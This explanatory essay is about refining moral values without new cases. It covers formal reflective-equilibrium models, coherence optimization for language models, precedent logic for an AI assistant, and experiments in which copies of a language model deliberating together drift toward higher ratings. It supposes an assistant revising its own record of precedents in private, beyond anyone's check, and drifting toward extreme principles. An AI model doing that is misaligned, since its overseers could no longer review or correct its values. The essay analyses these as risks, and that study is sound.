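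The study drew several critical commentaries, including Evans and Brandt's *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior* (2019). Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) rejected the suggestion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had compared real and imagined trolley problems in 2014 and 2015, before the mouse study. Even in the Ghent data, students who favoured sacrifice in hypothetical dilemmas pressed the real button faster and felt less doubt about it.

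It is still uncertain why real mice made students more willing to sacrifice one. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people with no experience of such choices may misjudge what they would do, or that refusing on paper is an easy way to look virtuous. They think the students who pressed the button were genuinely concerned for the greater good. But in an earlier experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the harm were real. Real situations may therefore weaken the rule against harming others even when the only gain is cash, in which case concern for the five mice may not fully explain the students' choices.

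## What formal models say about reflection with no new cases

The students at Ghent each made a single decision about the mice, but refinement takes many rounds, each building on the last. A formal model can simulate all of them. The modeller fixes the questions in advance, and a simulated agent revises its answers until it has no reason to change them again. Because the questions are fixed, any drift in the answers comes from reflection alone.

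Anyone building a formal model of reflective equilibrium has to decide how much added simplicity justifies giving up a judgment. Philosophers had mostly left that question open. In 2021, Beisbart and colleagues assigned numbers to this trade-off when they turned reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run.

### Scoring an agent's views

In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences, the negations of those sentences, and the arguments that connect them. For the trolley problem, the list might include "it is always obligatory to save the most lives" and "it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge". The agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts. Its theory is a set of principles, which are also sentences from the list, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them. The theory must be consistent, but the commitments may contain a hidden contradiction.

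The agent tries to do well on three measures:

- Account is the fit between the theory and the commitments. The agent loses a point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 of a point for each consequence of the theory that it has not accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness is the survival of the initial commitments. The agent loses a point for each one it has dropped or reversed, but new commitments cost nothing.

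To get a score for account or faithfulness, Beisbart and colleagues divide the lost points by the number of sentences on the list (not counting negations), square the result and subtract it from 1. On a list of ten sentences, losing one initial judgment costs 0.01 and losing three costs 0.09. For systematicity, they count the principles beyond the first and divide by the number of sentences the theory settles, then square and subtract as before. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1. The total is a weighted sum,

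score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

in which the three weights add up to 1.

The agent starts with its initial commitments and looks for the theory that scores best with them. Then it looks for the commitments that score best with that theory. It alternates between these steps, breaking ties at random, and stops when neither step changes anything. The score never falls, and since the list is finite, the process always ends.

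If faithfulness has no weight, any single principle gets a perfect score when the agent accepts exactly what follows from it. "Keep every secret" and "tell every secret" would score equally well, so the agent would have no reason based on the score to prefer either. The agent's starting judgments could still influence which one it reached.

### How an agent loses a harmless judgment

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the process with seven abstract sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. In one run, the agent starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. These are consistent, but neither sentence 1 nor sentence 2 accounts for all of them. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

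The agent first adopts a theory with two principles, sentences 2 and 3, though sentences 1 and 7 would have scored just as well. It then revises its commitments to fit the theory, which means rejecting sentence 4. In the next round it removes sentence 3 from the theory, because sentence 3 explains only itself and that doesn't justify the added complexity. Finally, it stops accepting sentence 3. It ends with one principle, having kept three of its five original judgments, reversed one and abandoned one.

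The agent gave up sentence 3 because nothing else supported it, although it contradicted nothing the agent believed. The squaring in the formula also contributed, since it makes a misfit count for more when there are already several others than when there are none. While the theory still clashed with sentence 4, the agent was willing to keep an extra principle to accommodate sentence 3. Once it had resolved that clash, an isolated misfit counted for very little.

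The decision to abandon sentence 3 in the last step was also close, since by the model's formulas it raises the total score by only about 0.001. If the weights had been 0.12 on faithfulness and 0.53 on systematicity, the agent would have kept sentence 3 as a judgment that its theory did not explain.

Changing one initial judgment can decide which principle the agent ends with, though different starting points can also lead to the same one. Because of the early tie, this agent could equally have ended with sentence 1 as its only principle and accepted sentence 4 instead of rejecting it. An agent that starts with the same views, except that it rejects sentence 6, faces no such tie and always ends with sentence 1. Two other starting points lead to the same result, including one with a hidden contradiction, which the agent resolves by dropping the sentence that causes it.

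### What further simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues had chosen those four examples, so they also ran the process from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the agent stopped at a state with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory implied all the agent's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. In another 500 runs, they kept the four original starting points and varied the weights at random, and the figures fell to 88% and 65%. These percentages don't measure whether the agent's final judgments are good.

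In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variations over a much wider range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform, because the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the length of the sentence list.

An appendix to their report, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves a sharper result for the versions without squaring. If faithfulness has more weight than account, the agent keeps all its initial commitments, including any that contradict each other. If account has more weight, the agent's commitments end up matching its theory exactly, however many initial commitments it has to give up. Bringing one judgment into line with the theory gains a point of account and loses at most a point of faithfulness, so the larger weight always determines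 the outcome. In the original model, squaring makes the shift from one outcome to the other gradual.

The same proof covers agents that may change only one sentence per step. Small steps can affect which theory such an agent settles on, but if account outweighs faithfulness, the agent will still keep revising until its theory implies every judgment it still holds.

Many philosophers have worried about the opposite problem, that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because people can make their prejudiced judgments coherent and keep them. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative methods. One looks for the smallest set of axioms behind the initial commitments and fits the commitments to it. The other keeps the initial commitments unless they are inconsistent, and then drops one at random. In 11,250 simulated setups,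 the model clearly outperformed these methods only for certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. The example with seven sentences puts 90% of the weight on those two measures. An agent with such weights is better able to escape its prejudices, but it will also abandon a harmless judgment like sentence 3.

### When the short principle wins

The model cannot include new cases because its list of sentences is fixed. The invented example below uses a simpler calculation to show what new cases might do. It merges account with faithfulness, drops the squaring, and scores simplicity as 1 divided by the number of clauses.

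Suppose an assistant has made 10 judgments about keeping secrets. A one-clause principle fits 7 of them and a three-clause principle fits all 10. If *s* is the weight on simplicity and *f* the weight on fitting the judgments, the one-clause principle scores *s* + 0.7*f* and the three-clause principle scores *s*/3 + *f*. The short principle wins when

(2/3)*s* > 0.3*f*, which means *s* > 0.45*f*.

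Now the assistant decides 10 real cases. The three-clause principle fits all of them, but the one-clause principle fits only 6. The one-clause principle now fits 13 of the 20 judgments, or 65%, and the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.525. Although the number of cases has doubled and the one-clause principle fits the new cases less well than the old ones, the assistant needs only a slightly stronger preference for simplicity to adopt it.

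The threshold barely moves because the assistant averages. If each misfit carries a fixed penalty instead, the short principle's total penalty rises from 3 to 7 and the threshold more than doubles. The table compares the two ways of counting for different sets of new cases. The last two columns give thresholds in different units, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| New cases | Total misfits of the short principle | Threshold for *s*/*f*, averaged | Threshold for *s*/*f*, summed |
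|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 10, all of which it fits | 3 of 20 | 0.225 | 4.5 |
| 10, of which it fits 7 | 6 of 20 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10, of which it fits 6 | 7 of 20 | 0.525 | 10.5 |

If a model averages misfits over all cases, new cases that the short principle fits make it more attractive, because they dilute the old misfits. An assistant that handles thousands of routine requests for secrecy could come to regard its few hard cases as negligible. If the model sums misfits instead, routine cases have no effect and every misfit adds resistance to simplifying. So new cases hold back simplification only if they include misfits, and strongly only if the misfits are summed.

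Real cases can even help the short principle. If the longer principle needs two more clauses to cover the four new misfits, its simplicity score falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the averaged threshold drops to about 0.44, slightly below its starting value.

The original model penalizes elaborate theories less in this respect. A theory with three principles loses 0.04 in systematicity if it settles ten sentences, but only 0.01 if it settles twenty. Adding sentences to the list would therefore reduce the penalty for extra principles, as long as the same principles settled the new sentences too. An agent that had to write a new clause for each new case would get no such reduction. Beisbart and colleagues also give every commitment the same weight, though they note that some could easily be given more.

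### Slow drift

Limiting only the pace of revision delays the loss of an assistant's original judgments but doesn't limit how many it eventually loses. Suppose the assistant has 100 judgments about secrecy, may revise them only once a year, and each year overturns 30% of the originals that still stand. After one year 70 remain, after two years 49, and after three years about 34. Even if a limit held the rate to 5% a year, fewer than half would remain after fourteen years.

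Whether the assistant notices the loss depends on what it compares its views with. Suppose it must keep at least 70% of its judgments. If it measures this against last year's views, it can pass the test every year while its original views disappear. If it measures against the original 100, it reaches the limit after one year and can't overturn any more of them. Beisbart and colleagues use the second method, always comparing the agent's current commitments with its initial ones.

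The squaring in their formula makes this choice even more important. On a list of ten sentences, the first judgment the agent loses adds 0.01 to the penalty, the second adds 0.03 and the tenth adds 0.19. If the model were altered so that the comparison began afresh after every revision, each loss would add only 0.01. Overturning all ten judgments one at a time would then carry a total penalty of 0.1, while overturning them all at once would carry a penalty of 1.

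Measuring against the original judgments also has drawbacks. It protects the mistakes among them, such as an eighteenth-century judge's certainty that sodomy deserved hanging, and it leaves later verdicts unprotected. In the model, abandoning a verdict that was not among an agent's initial commitments does not lower its faithfulness score, even if the agent reached that verdict in a difficult real case last year. To learn from real cases, the agent would have to add its decisions to the baseline as it made them.

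### Coherence as a source of answers

Language models can sometimes improve their accuracy without anyone telling them which answers are right. In debate, copies of a model argue for different answers. In bootstrapping, a model learns from labels it produced itself. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of labels that predict one another well. Some of these methods have matched training on correct labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation.

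One way to formalize reflection with no new cases is to compare every possible set of answers to a fixed list of questions, with one answer per question. The coherence of a set is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "a doctor may not tell an employer about a patient's illness" and, given that answer, 0.9 to "a lawyer may not reveal a client's confession". The pair has a probability of 0.72. The pair with the same first answer, but in which the lawyer may reveal the confession, has a probability of only 0.08, so it is less coherent.

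Checking every combination of answers would take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues pick one question at a time, draw a new answer to it given all the other current answers, and repeat. Under mild conditions, most of the sets of answers this search eventually visits are highly coherent. They discuss its resemblance to the alternating steps of reflective equilibrium, but the search has no separate theory and no term for faithfulness. It can replace any answer, including the initial ones.

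They show that maximizing coherence amounts to minimizing description length, the number of bits needed to write the answers down in an efficient code. Such a code uses fewer bits for likelier sets of answers. A set with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The pair of answers in which both professionals keep quiet takes about 0.5 bits, and the pair in which the lawyer talks takes about 3.6.

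Statisticians have long penalized description length to stop a model from fitting a few examples too closely, a technique called regularization. In the version that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the best set of answers is the one with the highest accuracy on some correctly labelled examples, minus a penalty that grows with description length. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. As with summing the misfits in the secrecy example, compressibility matters less when there is more outside evidence. With no labels, the probabilities the model learned in its original training alone determine the best set of answers.

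Those probabilities are called the prior, and the improvement also comes from them. Pretraining on a huge amount of text has already given the model a lot of information about which answers belong together, and the search for coherence extracts it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, using the prior closest to the process that generated the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available in practice.

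The method's success should therefore depend on how good an approximation the prior is. The proof covers the case in which the model has some labelled examples. It is a conjecture that a search with no labels can reach the same result under certain conditions. The theorem also concerns a lower bound, so it does not rule out another method doing better on typical questions. Qiu and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which coherence was a better guide to truthfulness than asking a language model to judge the answers, but they did not compare their penalty directly with others.

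### Compressible does not mean short

An AI optimizing for coherence need not end up with a one-line morality, because "compressible" here means compressible under the pretrained prior. Beisbart and colleagues count principles, whereas Qiu and colleagues count bits in a code based on the model's probabilities. A familiar mix of duties, with the usual exceptions, may need few bits because it appears so often in the training data. "Never break a confidence" is a short sentence, but a set of answers that follows it even when a tenant is about to die may be quite improbable under the prior and therefore need more bits.

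The number of questions could change which answers compress better. In another invented example, a model gives each conventional verdict a probability of 0.9, given the previous ones. It gives the first ten verdicts that follow a strict harm principle a probability of 0.1 each, and each later one 0.99 because it has learned the pattern. For 20 questions, the conventional answers take about 3 bits and the strict ones about 33. For 1,000 questions, the conventional answers take about 152 bits and the strict ones about 48. The strict answers compress better after roughly 240 questions, because most of their bits come from the first ten verdicts.

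An AI reasoning from a thousand of its own hypotheticals would easily pass that point, while one relying on twenty recorded decisions would not. Whether real models behave this way depends on how well they predict ordinary moral judgments, so the example shows only that the prior can fail to protect against a simple extreme principle.

The method also depends on what accuracy means in ethics. Qiu and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it matches one drawn from the process that generates the correct answers. If that process is what people write, the method will recover what people generally think. Under a model trained on English writing from 1785, hanging men for sodomy would presumably have counted as entirely coherent, and Bentham's essay against it would have been very hard to compress.

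### Whether values form a system

The hope that a model can correct itself through coherence assumes that truths connect to one another. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described "some relatively simple web of truth" in the world, to which lies do not connect. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz asks whether this holds for values. He calls truths systematic if they are consistent (free of contradiction) and cohesive (some can be inferred from others).

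Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. Someone who knows that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row, can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. If that last fact is missing from a model's training data, the model can in principle infer it from the others. These connections between truths also help to expose errors. For example, witnesses who have agreed on a false story will probably contradict something that a thorough detective can confirm.

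Value monists think that moral truths fit together in this way, because everything good is good for the same reason and can be measured on a single scale. Utilitarianism is the standard example. Value pluralists think there are several distinct values, which often conflict, and no common scale to settle the conflicts. For example, a person can't fully achieve both the pride in excellence that the ancient Greeks admired and the humility that Christians admire. Loyalty also conflicts with honesty, and justice with mercy. According to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Queloz cites, truths in science or history have to fit into one consistent system, but evaluative beliefs are not attempts to describe a single world.

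If the pluralists are right, it will be harder for an AI to fill gaps in its moral knowledge by inference. An assistant that has lost its verdict on the leaking boiler can't work it out from its verdicts on affairs and diagnoses unless some principle connects them. Queloz concludes that, in that case, people should rely less on AI to deliberate for them.

His argument depends on pluralism, which monists reject. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, thinks people need to make their values "clear and consistent" before they put them into machines. Pluralism also allows coherence in Qiu and colleagues' sense. Their method requires answers to predict each other, which is a weaker requirement than implying each other. A model can learn that people who keep a diagnosis secret usually report a gas leak, even if no single principle explains both.

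Pluralism weakens the step from coherence to truth. A claim about geography that fits nothing else on the map is probably wrong, but a moral judgment that fits nothing else may be like sentence 3, which the agent discarded because no principle implied it, even though it contradicted none of the agent's other views. Discarding such a judgment removes an error on the monist view, but may remove a separate value on the pluralist view.

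Conflicts between values are another difficulty, because Qiu and colleagues treat the possible answers to a question as mutually exclusive. An assistant asked whether to break a promise must settle on one answer, even if either answer would wrong somebody. Pluralists do not think such choices have to be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that two values can be comparable without a common unit, so there may be good reasons to put the tenant's life before the landlord's secret even if no formula ranks safety and loyalty in general.

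## Machines that learn norms from precedents

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has built a logic of precedent out of rankings, such as one that puts a tenant's life above a landlord's secret. He calls it the reason model and develops it at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025). He is mainly interested in courts, but he and his colleague Ilaria Canavotto have also proposed that a machine could learn norms this way, one decision at a time.

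### The reason model

The reason model describes a case by its factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. A decision consists of the factors present, the outcome and the court's reason, which is one or more of the factors on the winning side. This reason, and any stronger reason that includes it, then outranks every combination of opposing factors that was present. Under the test in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026), a court may make a new decision if the record, with that decision added, never ranks one reason above another in one case and below it in a different case.

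The landlord's assistant could keep its record in this form. Suppose it recognizes three factors that favour disclosure: a danger to life, a risk to somebody's savings, and a direct question from the person affected. Two factors favour silence: the assistant has promised to keep quiet, and someone who can deal with the matter already knows.

In the first case, the assistant warns the tenant because of the danger, so danger now outranks the promise. In the second, the tenant also asks whether the boiler is safe. The assistant has to tell him, because its only reason to stay silent would be the promise, which danger already outranks.

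In the third case, the tenant doesn't ask, and the gas company already has an engineer on the way. The assistant could warn the tenant again. It could also distinguish the first case and keep quiet because the gas company knows, but the promise alone wouldn't be enough reason. Suppose it keeps quiet. In the fourth case, a user confides that his business partner is about to lose her savings. Nobody's life is in danger, so the boiler decisions don't apply, and the assistant keeps its promise without having to distinguish them.

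| Case | For disclosure | For silence | Decision and reason | New comparisons settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaking boiler | Danger | Promise | Disclose, because of the danger | 4 |
| 2. The tenant asks | Danger, question | Promise | Disclose, because of the danger | 0 |
| 3. The gas company knows | Danger | Promise, already known | Keep silent, because it is already known | 2 |
| 4. The partner's savings | Savings | Promise | Keep silent, because of the promise | 2 |

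Three factors for disclosure can form seven reasons, and two factors for silence can form three, so there are 21 possible comparisons. The first case settles four of them, because danger beats the promise whether it appears alone, with either of the other two factors, or with both. After four cases, the assistant has settled eight comparisons and left 13 open. For example, if the tenant asks about the boiler while the engineer is on the way, the assistant may answer because he asked or keep silent because the gas company knows.

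The record contains no master principle. The assistant can't adopt "disclose whenever disclosure prevents more harm than it causes" without overruling the fourth case, since the partner would have been better off knowing. In the formal models of reflective equilibrium, dropping an early judgment only lowered an agent's score, whereas here the agent may not drop one at all. But an assistant that favours the harm principle can still use it to settle all 13 open comparisons as the cases come up.

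Lawyers often describe the same process as narrowing a rule. The first case gives the rule "disclose a danger to life", and the third adds "unless someone who can deal with it already knows". In an earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two seemingly different models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts are building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and modifying rules.

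### Norms acquired piecemeal

Canavotto and Horty proposed the machine version in 2022 as an alternative to two existing approaches. In one, designers write down all of a machine's norms in advance. In the other, they train it on data, which makes it hard to tell what norms it has learned. In Canavotto and Horty's proposal, the machine learns from a record of decisions and reasons that grows with experience and that people can still read.

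In a talk with the same title as their paper, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) described norms built up in this way as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of the project, which also involves the philosopher Eric Pacuit. The project's suggested application is a robot childminder. One can imagine such a robot asking whichever parent is at home whether a child may skip her piano practice to visit a sick friend, and treating the answer as a precedent for both parents.

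The parents will eventually contradict each other. Horty's test then stops working, because no new decision can make a contradictory record consistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), Canavotto examines a replacement Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add a contradiction to the record.

Suppose two copies of the assistant face the plain boiler case. One warns the tenant because of the danger, and the other keeps quiet because of the promise. A third copy facing the same facts may follow either. But if the tenant has also asked a direct question, the third copy must tell him about the danger. Keeping quiet would rank the promise above the danger and the question together. That contradicts the first copy's decision and goes further than the second copy's, which ranked the promise above the danger alone. So the conflicting precedents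 still settle this case. Canavotto proves that under this rule an agent always has at least one permitted decision, and that the record never requires both outcomes.

She also shows that a machine could apply the rule quickly. With ten factors on each side, checking every pair of opposing reasons would take more than a million comparisons. Her shortcut compares the new decision only with the precedents, and needs at most 300 comparisons when there are a hundred precedents on each side.

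### Early mistakes

A consistent record can still be a bad one. If the assistant had kept quiet in the very first boiler case because of its promise, the promise would outrank danger. It would then have to keep quiet whenever those were the only two factors, and could warn a tenant only when something else favoured disclosure, such as a direct question. Distinguishing later cases would limit the damage, but cases with only those two factors would still be decided wrongly until somebody overruled the precedent. The assistant's later decisions depend heavily on whether it gets its first cases right.

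*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) uses a set of decided cases to estimate how much each reason weighs. The method was at least 95% accurate under what the paper calls reasonable circumstances, and at least 80% accurate when the training cases were only a small share of all possible cases. It could also handle noisy and even contradictory data. A single bad precedent should do less harm under such a method than in Horty's model, because the other cases can outweigh it. But they can also outweigh a sound but unusual verdict, which Horty's model would have preserved.

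Another follow-up, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), builds on Horty's more general logic of conflicting reasons, aiming to fit it into agents that learn by trial and reward. One version of the logic uses a fixed ranking of reasons, while the other lets reasons change the ranking, so a promise might count for more in a doctor's surgery than in a pub.

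### Who chooses the factors

Adam Rigoni, who works on models of this kind, points out that they begin with cases that someone has already interpreted. Before the logic is applied, somebody has decided which facts count as factors and set the rules and rankings.

That choice can matter more than any of the decisions. Suppose the designers gave the assistant just two factors, "disclosure would prevent harm" and "I promised to keep this secret". The boiler case alone would settle which one outweighs the other, and the assistant would then reveal every affair and every diagnosis whenever doing so would prevent some harm. One real case, correctly decided, would have produced a simple, extreme principle. The record in the table avoids this only because its designers distinguished a danger to life from a risk to savings.

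Canavotto and Horty have since brought some of the interpretation into the model. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* builds on their earlier model, in which a court reaches its decision in steps, and the steps bind later courts too. The assistant could record that a slow leak counts as a danger to life, and would then have to respect that finding the next time a boiler leaked slowly. Somebody still has to choose the basic facts, such as the speed of the leak.

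An agent can also avoid following a precedent by changing the reason it gives for the earlier decision. Suppose the tenant in the first case had asked about the boiler, but the assistant gave only the danger as its reason. A later tenant in equal danger doesn't ask. The assistant should warn him, but it could claim that the earlier decision also depended on the question, so the precedent doesn't apply. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. Cardozo did much the same when he confined the exploding boiler case to "its special facts".

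Mullins shows that if courts may reinterpret precedents without limit, the reasons they give stop mattering. A precedent then binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, with every factor that favoured that side before and no new factor against it. Few cases would meet that standard. He defends the reason model by treating reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing, and by suggesting further limits on it. If an AI revised its own record in private, nobody would check whether it kept to those limits, as a higher court may do with a judge.

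### Case Repositories

A group at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, has tried to collect precedents for language models. Caputo, who began working with the group after drafting his essay, describes how Feng and colleagues built the cases in *Case Repositories* (2023).

The researchers took a fairly small set of seed cases from existing case studies and from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask about their legal troubles. One seed case asked for a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers wrote five kinds of answer an AI might give, from a warning that the request broke its content policy to a specific, factual reply. Legal experts discussed which answer they preferred and what would have changed their minds, such as learning that many of the game's players were children. From these discussions, the researchers identified key dimensions of the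 cases, including the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved.

A language model then varied the seed cases along those dimensions, for example by changing only a person's age. Finally, members of the public judged whether each new case belonged in the collection and how good an AI's responses to it were.

So most of the repository is invented. Even the forum posts are one person's account of a dispute, and the experts judged sample answers rather than advice for actual clients. The project's real-world input is mainly its judges. These experts and members of the public don't share the model's tendencies, so they can reject a case or an answer that the model would accept, although nobody has to live with the answer they choose.

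When Caputo wrote, the group intended to train a model on such cases but had not yet done so, which leaves open whether the cases would make a model's values more moderate. *Case Law Grounding*, a related paper by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, tests whether past decisions help people and language models reach a given group's verdicts on new cases. It does not examine how an agent's values change when it revises them repeatedly.

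### Caputo's case for legal methods

Caputo thinks principles are too vague for AI developers to predict what a model will do, so they need cases. His main example is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a list of written principles. In one experiment, Kundu and colleagues replaced the list with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model behaved quite well and detected harmful answers better than a model trained on human ratings. More specific principles gave the developers finer control.

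The principle in this experiment was about as short as a principle can be, and it did not make the model a fanatic, which is some evidence against the fear of short principles. The model probably interpreted "good for humanity" using its training data, which contain many ordinary judgments about what is good. Kundu and colleagues saw this as a potentially huge problem, because it leaves the interpretation to the AI and the result will vary with language and era.

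Cases would make the meaning of a value clearer. A model that has seen people decide what is fair in many situations has more information than the word "fair" provides. Caputo wants the cases to come from varied cultures, because the same value can call for opposite practices. Out of piety, some people take off a head covering to pray and others put one on. A model that had seen only one of these customs might mistake that custom for the value.

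Caputo himself raises the most serious objection, which is that cases can't guide a model until something determines which resemblances matter, as with the car, the carriage and the scaffold. In *Case Repositories*, experts name the key dimensions, and their choice excludes everyone who would have named different ones. A model could perhaps infer the dimensions from where people's verdicts change, but Caputo concedes that this might take enough cases to cover nearly every possible situation.

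He proposes that the public first choose principles. A language model would then generate cases that apply each principle, and people would judge whether it had applied the principle properly. When people who started from different principles agree on a verdict, that verdict becomes a fixed point for the model. The public would also debate which similarities should count, much as Congress can pass a law when it thinks a court has extended a rule in the wrong direction. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives up the hope that cases could replace principles, because principles are again the standard for judging which cases are similar.

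Caputo's comparison of precedent to training data also has a weak point. Both carry past patterns into new decisions, but a judge who departs from a binding precedent has to name a relevant difference or overrule it. Training adjusts a model to fit its examples overall, so the model may get one of them wrong, and nothing in the process requires an explanation. A developer who wants binding precedents would probably have to keep a record outside the network and check decisions against it, as Canavotto and Horty's approach makes possible.

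### Real and invented precedents

Horty's definition of a case doesn't include whether the case happened. The ranking in the table would be the same if the assistant had made up all four cases. The order and timing of the cases don't affect the ranking either, because the model treats the record as a set of decided cases.

Suppose the assistant invents a fifth case. A cashier has confessed to taking £20 from the till, the firm's auditor already knows, and the assistant has promised to say nothing. The shop's owner asks whether any money is missing. The assistant decides it would tell her, because she asked. The logic permits this decision because it contradicts nothing in the record. But the decision ranks a direct question above all the reasons for silence, which settles ten of the 13 open comparisons. From then on, the assistant must reveal any secret to any affected person who asks, even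 if it has promised to keep the secret and someone else already knows.

That is a simple extreme principle, and the assistant reached it through a perfectly consistent series of precedents. A real cashier would have had the same effect. How far a decision reaches depends on its facts and its stated reason. If *n* opposing factors are present, the winning side has *m* factors in the whole vocabulary, and the reason cites *k* of them, the decision covers

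(2ⁿ − 1) × 2^(*m* − *k*)

comparisons. For the cashier, this is 3 × 4 = 12, two of which the boiler case had already settled. If the owner's savings had also been at risk and the assistant had cited both factors, the decision would have covered only six. Schauer's advice to decide early cases narrowly therefore has an exact meaning here, which is to cite more of the facts.

The source of the cases can still matter indirectly. The broadest precedents come from cases that set a single factor against every factor on the other side. Real disputes rarely have this structure, but anyone inventing a case can give it one, and a philosopher testing one consideration will often want to. An assistant that worked through its hypotheticals first might settle nearly every comparison before it reached the case of the landlord's boiler, and then learn very little from that case.

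The model also doesn't record what happened after a decision. The tenant may have got out in time, or the landlord may have stopped telling the assistant about leaks, but the ranking stays the same either way. These outcomes can change the record only if someone with the authority to overrule a precedent hears about them and acts. Real cases give that person more information than hypotheticals do, because the people involved, such as the cashier and the owner, can complain.

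*Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that only democratic institutions should be allowed to set new legal precedent, so that the law continues to express human values. Under the same rule, the cashier's case would have entered the assistant's record only if people had approved the decision. The rule would still allow invented cases, which the public panels in *Case Repositories* already judge.

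Courts treat a judge's remark about a hypothetical case as dictum, which doesn't bind later courts. The reason model makes no such distinction, but a designer could add it by marking each entry in the record as real or invented and letting a real decision override any invented one it contradicts. The assistant could then prepare for a landlord's request by working through any number of imagined boiler cases, and still change its mind when a real tenant was in danger.

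## What language models conclude when they deliberate among themselves

When an assistant invents its own cases, a developer can have several copies of the same language model discuss each one until they agree. This is cheap and brings in no new information from the world. Experiments of this kind show in which direction refining values without real cases shifts language models, although most measure opinions or written statements, which are only a rough guide to values.

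Psychologists have found that people who discuss a moral dilemma in a small group become more willing to approve of harming one person to benefit several. They call this the utilitarian boost. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same effect in six language models.

### Six rounds of discussion

In the solo condition, a copy of the model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the choice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Their instructions were to work towards a consensus, change their opinion if the arguments warranted it, and end each message with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating, with the whole discussion still visible to it.

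Groups gave higher ratings than models working alone. With all six models pooled, the shift was 0.31 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were about 1.36 times as high after discussion. If a model working alone rated some act 5 or higher 40% of the time, this shift would raise that to about 48%.

The shift was larger in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm the victim directly, for example by pushing him. There it was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise the 40% to 55%. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save many, the ratings did not change significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues also give a figure for each model:

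| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

For GPT-4.1, the shift was significant only in groups of three. For all the models together, pairs and triads did not differ significantly.

A strict utilitarian sees no difference between pushing a man and flipping a switch if the same number of people live and die. The researchers expected models working alone to be warier of direct harm. If they were, discussion led them to treat direct and indirect harm more alike, as value systematization would. But even after the largest of these shifts, a model is still far from applying one principle without exceptions. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

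### How a rating climbs from 2 to 7

One of the discussions that Keshmirian and colleagues published concerns a parent in occupied territory. An enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of the parent's two children if the parent hands that child over, and on both if the parent refuses. The first copy rated handing over a child at 2. The second gave it 3, stressing that the parent was coerced. By the end of the second round, the ratings were 4 and 5, and the second copy had called the choice an act of "moral resilience". In the fourth round, it added that the parent might grow as a person through the ordeal. Both copies finished the discussion at 6, and the first raised its rating to 7 in its private reflection.

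Neither copy learned a new fact or ever lowered its rating. Both treated the complexity of the case as a reason to rate the choice higher, although it could just as well have made them less sure. The high rating is not outrageous in itself, because the child the parent hands over would have died anyway. The way the copies reached it is more worrying, because each mostly praised the other's last point and then built on it.

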